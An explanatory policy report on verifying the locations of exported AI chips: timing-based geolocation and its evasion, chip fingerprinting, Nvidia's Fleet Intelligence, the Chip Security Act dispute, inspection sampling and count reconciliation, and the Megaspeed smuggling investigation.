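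Avellar and Grunewald warn that evaders might shorten response times with private fibre and fast connections. This can fool a verifier that estimates distance from the usual speed of internet traffic. Suppose replies from Shenzhen to Singapore normally take 45 ms and the verifier accepts anything under 35 ms as local. A chip in Shenzhen that replies in 30 ms over a direct private line would pass. Using the physical limit on signal speed instead prevents this, but it rejects more chips that really are local and whose traffic takes a roundabout route.

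Repeating the measurement helps with ordinary congestion. If a chip answers 50 fresh challenges in times ranging from 4 to 60 ms, the verifier can use the fastest time and conclude that the chip is within 400 km, because network noise only adds time. Repetition doesn't help a provider whose traffic always takes a long detour. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists converting delay into distance as an unsolved technical issue, and suggests data about the network's layout and satellite communication links as additional evidence.

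### How many servers

One nearby server may be enough to show that a chip isn't in China, but showing which country it is in can take several. Each server's reply time limits the chip to a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. A 1 ms reply to a server in Singapore puts the chip within 100 km of it, an area that includes southern Johor, all of Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam. A second server in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, would barely narrow this down. A server among the Johor data halls would do better, because a reply within 0.1 ms would put the chip within 10 km of it, provided that signing the reply added almost no delay.

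For export controls, verifying a chip's location is harder near China's border. Hanoi is about 140 km from the nearest Chinese territory, so a server there can rule out China only if the chip replies within 1.4 ms, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, or about 0.9 ms, assuming the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Singapore has more than ten times as long to reply to a local server.

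*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that locating chips by timing their replies is feasible but relatively imprecise. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) presents a design for locating machines from internet delays. In its baseline test, the system used a good network of servers and identified locations to within 100 km over a large part of the area covered. The design still works when some servers report inflated distances. The test located internet addresses, so the result doesn't include the time an AI chip would take to sign a reply.

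The cost is modest. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington research group, estimates that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' software would add less than $1 million, and they recommend placing servers most densely near countries where diversion is likely.

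### Chips that don't answer

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method works only once a data centre has installed and connected the chip. A chip cannot sign anything before then, so the method cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. This is a serious gap, because smugglers often act at that stage. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports the chips lawfully into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China.

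The check can still reveal such a diversion indirectly, but only if the verifier knows which chips should have responded, because a diverted chip that never connects leaves no record in the system. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends a central chip registry partly for this reason. With a registry, a verifier could give each buyer a deadline for bringing its chips online and then investigate any that have not responded.

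A chip can also go silent for innocent reasons, such as a breakdown. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, about one of the Johor hall's 256 modern chips would need replacing each year. One silent chip would therefore be unremarkable, but the provider would need to explain 16, and should be able to show the broken parts or the repair records.

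Some data centres permanently keep their machines off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, accepts that these sites need periodic visits instead.

### Satellites, addresses and signed reports

Satellite positioning works badly for chips in data centres. Its signals are too weak to get through the walls, as Transformer explains, and fairly easy to fake. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, recommends satellite positioning for phones and laptops but timed replies for AI chips. An antenna on the roof could receive the signals, but it would show only its own location, so a provider could leave it in Johor and move the servers.

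Network addresses are even weaker evidence of location. Commercial databases match internet addresses to places, but a user can route traffic through a computer elsewhere and appear to be there. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an expired draft for the internet standards body IETF, describes this kind of location evidence as easy to fake. An address in Shenzhen would still be a good reason to ask questions, since an evader has no motive to fake one.

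An operator can also sign a report of where its chips are. The signature shows who made the claim, which helps a prosecutor if the claim turns out to be false, but it adds no evidence that the claim is true.

Chips can also monitor each other. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that constantly check whether their neighbours are present. This tells the verifier that the chips are together but not where they are, and an evader would have to move the whole group at once. Adding timed replies from a few of the chips could locate the hall they are in without requiring every chip to answer the landmark server.

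### The H100 demonstrations and Nvidia's software

Engineers have shown that Nvidia's H100 can send the timed replies needed for a location check, but the public evidence is thin. Transformer reports a successful demonstration that used servers rented from Google's cloud, which suggests that a verifier might not need to build its own network. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype "rudimentary". Dorsey's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) cites H100 demonstrations in support of making location checks standard. None of the three sources names the team responsible or gives a measured accuracy, so they don't show how often the check would misplace a chip.

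Google may have more practical experience. Two people told Reuters that its parent company, Alphabet, uses a similar method to track its AI chips between data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. However, Google is mainly guarding against theft, and it controls the chips and the software at both ends, while a verifier checking a dishonest provider controls neither.

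Nvidia's own location software became public in December 2025. It estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Decoder, citing Reuters. Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately to customers and planned to make it optional, according to TechInformed's report on the same Reuters story. Nvidia then publicly described the product as a tool that customers could choose to install to manage large numbers of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, because a smuggler can decline to install it.

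The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, is free and generally available. According to Nvidia, it checks a chip's identity using a small program on each server, which collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings that the chip has signed. A remote Nvidia service compares these measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or whenever the customer asks.

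Nvidia gives much less information about location. The dashboard groups machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location into "compute zones". These zones seem to be labels from enrolment, so they aren't independent evidence of where the machines are. Nvidia gives no accuracy figure for any location measurement.

The identity check also works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. If the Johor hall's 256 modern chips were H100s and its 100 older ones were A100s, Fleet Intelligence could not attest any of them. This seems to be a limit of the product rather than the chips, because the demonstrations used H100s.

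On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool will verify which chips these providers have and where they are, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a provider that ignores it.

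### Stolen keys and stand-ins

A timed reply locates whatever device holds the key. If a provider forwards the challenge from Johor to a chip in Shenzhen, the extra distance will measurably delay the reply. But if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in another device, that device can stay in Johor and answer correctly while the real chip works in Shenzhen.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) treats the threat of key extraction as serious because Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. The attack requires laboratory equipment and skill, and it must succeed on each chip separately unless a shared flaw exposes many keys at once. A government could probably extract the keys from some chips, but the process may be too slow to be worthwhile for a smuggler with thousands of chips.

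Tee and Happel's remedy is to identify a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key. In their test, the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The verifier sends a number, called a seed, that changes the conditions of the race, so a fingerprint recorded for one seed is useless for the next. The manufacturer would have to record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it.

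Tee and Happel tested this fingerprinting on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip. Eight of the ten runs served as the record and the other two as the test. A single test run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing. When they took the better match from two test runs, they identified the right chip every time. The result is promising, but the test was small. Tee and Happel caution that they have not shown that fingerprints stay stable as chips age, travel or change temperature, or that nobody could simulate a chip well enough to imitate its fingerprint.

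The length of the calculation is another obstacle. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, while a signal takes 26 ms to travel by fibre from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. An evader who made the calculation 1 per cent faster would save 29 ms, enough to hide the whole round trip. Registration would also be slow, because daily checks for five years would use 1,825 seeds, and recording eight runs for each would occupy a chip for almost 12 hours before sale.

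Stronger physical protection would address the problem more directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for chips with a secure processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure, argues that such protection would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are on existing chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommends aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering, since no hardware is completely tamper-proof. This seems a realistic goal for export controls, because a provider that knows its chips may be inspected has to worry about leaving marks.

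The landmark servers are also a weak point. Avellar and Grunewald note that someone who gains control of one can falsify its measurements without touching the chip. Using several servers run by different operators makes this harder.

### The dispute over security and privacy

The argument over location checks has centred on the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require companies to verify where exported AI chips are. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could certainly verify chip locations. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology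 Review, reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's November announcement is better evidence, because the company is unlikely to require customers to use a tool it considers unworkable. However, the announcement doesn't show how well the tool works against a dishonest customer.

Critics also said the bill's 180-day deadline was unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. Supporters reply that chips already contain the necessary keys, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimates that a software update could take as little as six months, according to Transformer. The critics are right that new protective hardware would take years, and a software update would not provide it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how strong a check has to be before it is worth requiring.

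The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law objects that the bill would create new vulnerabilities in American chips. It compares the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design that encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys, and that only one commercial phone used. Supporters answer in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* that the bill requires no backdoor and rules out any reading that would require a kill switch, a mechanism for disabling chips remotely. The comparison with Clipper is weak, because a signed random number doesn't let anyone decrypt a customer's data. Still, any new software that answers messages from outside could contain a flaw, and a flaw present in every exported chip would be very useful to an attacker.

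Foster's next plan may prolong fears of a kill switch. The current bill would only show where chips are, but he intends to propose a licence for operating advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify the licence before going online. A foreign buyer could reasonably see the location check as a step towards that requirement.

DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* sets out the position of the technology trade association ITI, whose main concern is privacy. ITI warns that allies already worry about American technology and that a version of the bill mentions "workload verification methods", which could mean reporting what customers run. Supporters reply that a timed exchange reveals a chip's approximate location and nothing about the data on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a chip that would reveal even less by measuring its own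 distance from a server and proving only that it is in a permitted area. Both points address location privacy but not the objection to workload reporting, which only a change to the bill's wording could settle.

Nvidia's product, Fleet Intelligence, collects more data than a location check needs. It records power use, memory traffic and how busy each chip is, which can help show whether a customer is training a model. Nvidia has published the code of the program that runs on customers' servers, so customers can see what it sends, and the program cannot change the chip's settings. A separate tool that handled only the signed reply would give customers less to worry about.

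Opponents also argue that the checks wouldn't work well enough to justify these risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law considers location methods unreliable and untested at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, concedes that software checks are easier to deceive than protected hardware, but argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That argument is persuasive for large commercial smugglers, who have to make a profit, but much less so for a government willing to attack the keys of a few hundred chips one by one.

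### What a verified location leaves unknown

Suppose all 256 modern chips in the Johor hall reply to a nearby server within 1 ms, and an inspector finds no sign of tampering. The verifier then has strong evidence that the chips were within 100 km of the server at that moment. The replies don't show who operates or owns the chips. A key identifies a chip, and a registry might match that chip to its first buyer, but the key and the delay stay the same if the chip is later sold or leased.

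The measurement also can't identify who is using the chips. The landmark server would record the same reply times whether the hall's customer was a developer in Shanghai or a Malaysian hospital analysing scans. A verifier needs the rental contracts, payment records and login data to tell them apart.

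## Inspecting sites and reconciling chip counts

An end-use check is an official visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and that the buyer is using them as declared. For AI chips, an inspector takes the seller's list of serial numbers to the data hall and checks it against the chips in the racks. This works even for chips that can't answer a timed signal, such as those still in boxes or permanently offline. But the chips can be moved the day after a visit, so verifiers also compare sales, customs and power records over longer periods.

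### How an end-use check works

To enter a building in Malaysia or Singapore, US officials need permission from the host government and usually from the company too. BIS inspects sites using export control officers posted at American embassies or agents sent from the United States, and local officials often go with them. In China, the commerce ministry arranges and attends each visit. A chip seller can also inspect its customers' sites if the sales contract gives it that right, but a landlord who didn't sign the contract could turn the seller's staff away.

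Inspectors make some checks before BIS grants a licence, to establish that the buyer is a real business with somewhere to put the goods. After delivery, the inspector compares the serial numbers on the invoice and packing list with the labels on the machines. Labels are easy to move, and a closed server may be empty or hold cheaper chips. Opening some of the servers or reading the chips' serial numbers through software is more reliable, and getting a digitally signed reply from each chip is more reliable still.

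No general rule sets how much notice a company gets before an inspection. Arranging a visit through a foreign ministry usually takes days or weeks, long enough to borrow servers from another hall. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* describes smuggling schemes in which companies removed the chips from servers after an inspection. It also reports an accusation that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward. A second, unannounced visit would help against both tricks, and a seller can reserve the right to one in its contract.

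BIS cannot force a government to allow a visit, but it can penalize the company if the government refuses. Under a policy from October 2022, if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the stricter Entity List.

BIS has few people for this work. It made about 1,500 end-use checks worldwide in 2023, across all controlled products, and in 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress then raised its budget by about 23 per cent, to $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, but new officers take time to hire and post. Malaysia alone had 55 of its 117 approved data centre projects in operation by November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). One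 officer spending two days at each of the 55 would need 110 working days, about half a year, to visit them all once.

### How many chips to look at

An inspector doesn't have to find every chip. If a share f of the chips on the declared list is missing and the inspector picks n of them at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the chips is missing, each pick has a 1 − f chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance that the inspector notices nothing in n picks is (1 − f)^n. With 5 per cent missing and 59 picks, that chance is 0.95^59, or about 0.05, so the inspector detects the problem about 95 per cent of the time.

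The number of picks hardly depends on the length of the list. The formula is nearly exact for a provider with 100,000 chips and slightly overestimates the picks needed for a small one. In the Johor hall, with 18 of 356 chips missing, 54 picks would be enough.

Smaller shortfalls take many more picks to catch. For a 95 per cent chance of catching one, the inspector needs 299 picks if the shortfall is 1 per cent and 2,995 if it is 0.1 per cent. This matters most for large providers. About 750 H100 chips reach the threshold in the November 2026 rule, but they make up only 0.75 per cent of a list of 100,000. Catching a shortfall of that size with the same confidence takes 398 picks.

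The formula holds only if the inspector draws the sample. If the provider decides which racks to open, an inspector who checks 59 chips learns only that the provider has those 59. Each chip must also have an identity that the inspector can check, or the provider could show the same servers in two halls on different days.

Checking whole servers for convenience can also make an inspection less likely to find missing chips. Suppose the hall's 256 modern chips should fill 32 servers, and two whole servers are gone. An inspector who picks 64 chips at random from the list has about a 99 per cent chance of discovering this. One who picks eight servers at random and checks all 64 chips in them has only a 44 per cent chance, because the missing chips all belong to the same two servers. Picking chips at random takes longer, since the inspector must visit nearly every server, but the higher chance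 of detection is worth the extra time.

A chip that is missing or not responding may have broken down. If 0.5% of an honest provider's chips are away for repair on any given day, a sample of 59 will include at least one of them about a quarter of the time.

An inspector can find declared chips that are missing by sampling from the list and looking for those chips in the racks. To find chips that the provider never declared, the inspector has to pick chips in the racks and look them up on the list. Neither method finds chips in a hall that the provider has concealed.

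### Comparing the records

Reconciliation starts with everything suppliers delivered and subtracts whatever the provider can account for:

unaccounted = delivered − lawfully re-exported − returned or scrapped − found on site

Suppose suppliers delivered 320 modern chips to Tanjung Compute for the Johor hall. Customs recorded no exports, the manufacturer took back 4 faulty chips, and the inspector found 256 in the racks and 8 in a storeroom. That leaves 320 − 0 − 4 − 264 = 52 chips unaccounted for. They may be in China, at a second site, or with another Malaysian company that bought them. The provider has to explain 52 specific serial numbers, which is harder than answering a general question about diversion.

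The figures come from sources that count different things:

| Source | What it can count | What it cannot count |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Chips or servers sold to the first buyer, often by serial number | Later resales, or purchases from other suppliers |
| Customs records | Declared shipments and their value | Smuggled or misdescribed goods, and often the chips inside each server |
| Site inspection | Chips present on the day | Chips at other sites, or departures afterwards |
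| Power use | The approximate scale of activity | The number and model of chips, especially idle ones |
| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and substations | Chips, owners and users |

Power use gives only a rough chip count, partly because different chips draw different amounts. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.3 per chip, while a rack with 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 per chip. A load of 68.4 megawatts could therefore mean 54,000 of the older chips or 35,000 of the newer ones, before allowing for cooling or idle machines. The Vanguard USA cites a Tom's Hardware article that calls it "virtually impossible" to count accelerators from power use alone. Power records are better for catching a provider that claims far more busy chips than it runs, such as one that reports 35,000 but draws only 5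 megawatts.

Serial numbers in financial records can help trace chips. In November 2026, Bloomberg found the serial numbers of a rack with 72 restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese financing documents, which placed the rack in a Shanghai data centre. According to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026), a Shanghai company had pledged the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* reports that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, then traced the numbers to its own shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that Gigabyte had the required export permits and a signed promise against resale to restricted destinations.

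This is unusually good evidence of diversion because it links individual machines from a lawful sale to an unlawful destination. It still rests on documents, and nobody has published the rack's route from Malaysia to Shanghai. The discovery also depended on luck, since the rack might never have appeared in any record open to outsiders if the Shanghai company hadn't wanted a loan.

### Malaysia's disclosure duties

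Malaysia has had few records to use in reconciling chip counts. It requires no permit to import AI chips, though since July 2025 it has required one to export or re-export high-performance American chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. The government could check export permits, but it had no list of the chips that should still be in the country, and smugglers wouldn't apply for permits. Operators also didn't have to name their users. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

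Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a plan on 12 November 2026 to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The government also wanted to know who operates each centre, which large cloud company is behind it and where it is. The Vanguard USA, citing the national news agency, wrote that Malaysia "will" put the requirement in law, while *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) described a law under consideration. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that the Digital Ministry expects to bring its data centre bill to Parliament in 2027. In the meantime, the trade ministry is collecting information about operators' customers.

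Johari later limited the duty to chips under US export controls. This spares operators from listing ordinary graphics cards, but a provider could keep a restricted chip off the list by describing it as an unrestricted model. An inspector could catch this, but Johari hasn't said whether officials will visit sites or whether operators must report models and serial numbers. Without serial numbers, an operator could replace a diverted chip with a different one and keep its total correct.

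The duty may also fall on companies that don't know who uses the machines. Many Malaysian data centres rent space to tenants who bring their own servers. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times says these landlords may know little about the end users, and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. A landlord can still report how much power each tenant draws. Malaysia also plans to charge operators for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use, which may make reserved capacity a better guide to how many machines they expect to run.

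The Rakyat Post reports that Johari has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its know-your-customer records. This may help verification more than the disclosure duty does, because the operator doesn't write Nvidia's sales records. If Nvidia and the server makers reported selling 10,000 chips to a company that declared 8,000, Malaysia would know which company to inspect.

### Agreements based on declared chips

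Several proposals for international AI agreements would extend this kind of accounting to whole countries. Each government would declare its chips, and the others would check the declaration. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often replace them.

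In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommend several kinds of check so that verification can still work if one fails. They describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They caution that developers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology.

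Random sampling would work well on declared chips, and a sample of 59 is as informative for a country as for a company. Undeclared chips are a harder problem. To estimate their number, inspectors would have to compare all declarations with total factory output. Suppose factories made 2 million chips and governments declared 1.96 million. The gap is only 2 per cent, which careless scrap records might explain, but 40,000 H100-class chips would be enough for more than 50 clusters at the November rule's threshold.

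A government can also do things that a dishonest company can't, such as falsifying its customs records or barring inspectors from a military site. Whistleblowers can help by revealing a data hall that appears on no list. The agreement would have to protect them and their families, which may be difficult if they live under the government they accuse.

### Megaspeed's owners and money

Officials in three countries have examined Megaspeed, the Singapore provider. The press has reported allegations that it sent restricted chips to China and, separately, that it bought chips for data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia on behalf of a Chinese company. The alleged purchases could breach US rules even though the chips stayed outside China, according to The Rakyat Post's *Nvidia Chip Controversy With Malaysian Links, But MITI Says No Probe Yet* (2026), which summarises The New York Times. Megaspeed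 denies wrongdoing.

Business filings reported in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) show that Megaspeed was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Its sole owner is Swiftdata, another Singapore company, which was incorporated in October 2023. The only listed officers of both companies are two Singapore citizens, Tan Yong Pong and the company secretary. The filings establish each company's legal identity and connect Megaspeed to the Chinese gaming business 7Road, but they don't identify the beneficial owner.

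Megaspeed's accounts leave it unclear who paid for the chips. Its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, but its cash flow statement shows only $844,555 spent on investments that year. A company can acquire hardware without spending its own cash, for example by buying on credit or through a lender that pays the supplier directly. Either would be lawful, but a verifier should ask for the contracts.

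Alibaba lent money to Megaspeed through subsidiaries in June 2024 and remained its largest customer, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in ABP Live's *Megaspeed And The High-Stakes Battle To Get Nvidia's Advanced Chips Into China* (2026). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* adds that an Alibaba-owned company in Singapore had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. As both a lender and the largest customer, Alibaba may have some control over Megaspeed, but Business Today notes that the available information doesn't show the size of the investment, any ownership stake or whether Alibaba had operational control.

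### Imports against capacity

Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases come mainly from trade records and vary with the period covered. The New York Times first reported about $2 billion in October 2025, and later reported $4.8 billion for June 2024 to February 2026. Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion from 2023 to November 2025. These totals are compatible, but accounts of the first report differ on what happened to the chips. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, wrote that Megaspeed allegedly made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. A year later, Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* mentioned only re-export.

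Tom's Hardware reports that in December 2025 Bloomberg found a gap between Megaspeed's imports and its disclosed data centre capacity. As a rough illustration, if hardware costs $30,000 per older chip and $50,000 per newer one, $4.6 billion buys about 153,000 older chips or 92,000 newer ones. Using the earlier power figures, either purchase would need roughly 180 to 195 megawatts. A provider with much less capacity than that would have to show where the rest of the chips were.

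The gap is a good reason to inspect, but it doesn't show that chips went to China. The unaccounted-for chips could have been in storage, in halls that Megaspeed hadn't disclosed or in halls still being fitted out. Customs values may also include networking equipment. The comparison can't test the second allegation, because chips bought for a Chinese company would need the same power in Malaysia as any others.

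### The visits to Megaspeed and their results

The chronology below is based on press reports, testimony and Mint's account of the joint statement that the US Commerce and Justice departments issued on 16 November 2026.

| Date | Governments, landlord and press | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation | |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | |
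| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singapore police visit Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang | Puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| November 2025 | | Its chief executive says it has found "no diversion" to China |
| December 2025 | Bloomberg reports the gap between imports and capacity | Says its inquiry found no diversion and no Chinese shareholders |
| February 2026 | A landlord tells lenders it has reassigned capacity meant for Megaspeed | |
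| 16 November 2026 | Commerce and Justice describe the investigation and disclose no charges | |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List | |
| 3 December 2026 | The Justice Department is still investigating | Its chief executive testifies that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections |

The December 2026 testimony makes Nvidia's statements in late 2025 look much weaker. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that his general counsel had put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list after Megaspeed blocked some efforts to inspect shipments. Six months after that listing, Nvidia publicly cited its visits as a reason for confidence. Both accounts can be true, since a company may find nothing wrong in the halls it is allowed to see. But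 Nvidia left out the blocked visits, which were the most informative part of the result. A verifier learns little about closed halls by inspecting only the ones the provider opens.

Nvidia was also not an independent verifier. Jensen Huang had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and he told the senators that he had not reported it to Nvidia's board or the government. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he also testified that he learned of the "no sell" decision only later. If so, the relationship didn't prevent the listing, but it is still a reason for someone else to repeat Nvidia's checks.

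The official visit of June 2025 took place in Singapore. According to CNA, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said that companies under investigation had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and that the servers had not entered the Singapore market. Agents visiting Megaspeed in Singapore could therefore meet its staff and examine its papers, but probably could not examine most of its chips. The joint statement gives no count of the chips the agents saw.

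Megaspeed has nonetheless presented the visits as evidence in its favour. In December 2025, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had made "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" over the previous six months and that there was no evidence of illegal activity. The Business Times asked the ministry which facilities it had visited and what it had found, but had received no answer when it published *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit*. Days later, the ministry said that any visits were routine monitoring and that it had "never cleared" Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. An inspection report that gives the address, the serial numbers checked and the result would make such disputes much less likely.

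### Which questions the checks answered

The June 2025 interview and the Singapore police investigation showed more about who ran Megaspeed than the company register did. The register listed Alice Huang as a director only from March to November 2023, but the US agencies interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. Singapore's police later warned her for knowingly understating her role in the company. They found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, and their investigation of Megaspeed continues.

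Nvidia's "no sell" list records the company's decision but doesn't show whether supply stopped. According to Tom's Hardware, The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix received large shipments for eight months after the listing. Tom's Hardware also relays Nvidia's argument that the Commerce Department had permitted shipments to Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, has asked whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), a partisan commentary that quotes him, says the Commerce Department's statement didn't address the point. Other companies could also have supplied the hardware, since the ban covered only Nvidia's own sales. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia equipment between 2024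 and 2026 from suppliers that included a Gigabyte unit.

Bridge Data Centres told lenders in February 2026 that it had given 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed to another cloud company, Zenlayer, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Business Times. This is evidence only about capacity at one site, and because the capacity was earmarked, Megaspeed may never have installed anything there. The reassignment made it more urgent to ask where chips bought for that site would go.

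The Shanghai rack doesn't settle the smuggling allegation either. Press reports link the data centre where it turned up to Alice Huang, but *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* notes that Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed diverted the hardware. Newsbricks reports that Gigabyte's customer isn't one of the seven companies BIS listed. At the December hearing, Jensen Huang accepted that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed was responsible.

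BIS added seven companies, including Megaspeed, to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports. That is a much lower bar than proving a crime. The list also includes MSFusion, a Malaysian company that a property developer had described in stock exchange filings as a Megaspeed subsidiary. MSFusion denies that Megaspeed or its subsidiaries have any equity relationship with it, according to *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist*, so it is disputed whether MSFusion is part of the Megaspeed group.

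No published check shows how many of Megaspeed's chips are still in its halls, whether any went to China or who directed their use. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix re-exported any. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to inventory its chips, but the count will persuade few people if Megaspeed also chooses what the lawyers see. It would be more convincing if inspectors started from the suppliers' serial numbers, visited the Malaysian and Indonesian halls on the same day and chose which chips to check.

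## Rules that list the permitted methods

Nvidia, the Commerce Department and Megaspeed's lawyers each chose how to check Megaspeed, which is partly why their results are hard to compare. A rule with a closed list of permitted methods takes that choice away, because even good evidence doesn't satisfy the rule if it comes from an unlisted method.

### What a list has to settle

A rule that lists the permitted methods must also specify how each one is carried out. Suppose a regulator accepts either timed replies from the chips or a visit by an inspector as proof that 256 chips are in the Johor hall. One reply from one chip would count as a timed reply, so the rule has to specify how many chips must reply, how fast and to whose server. A tour of only the racks that the provider chose to open would count as a visit, so the rule has to require the inspector to draw, say, 59 serial numbers at random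 and check those chips.

The regulator also has to decide whether providers can use either method or must use both. Allowing either lets a provider whose chips are permanently offline comply, but it also lets a dishonest provider choose the method that is easier to fool. Requiring both makes cheating harder, but the offline site can never comply. Someone also needs the power to add and remove methods, and if the procedure is slow, known weaknesses will remain in place.

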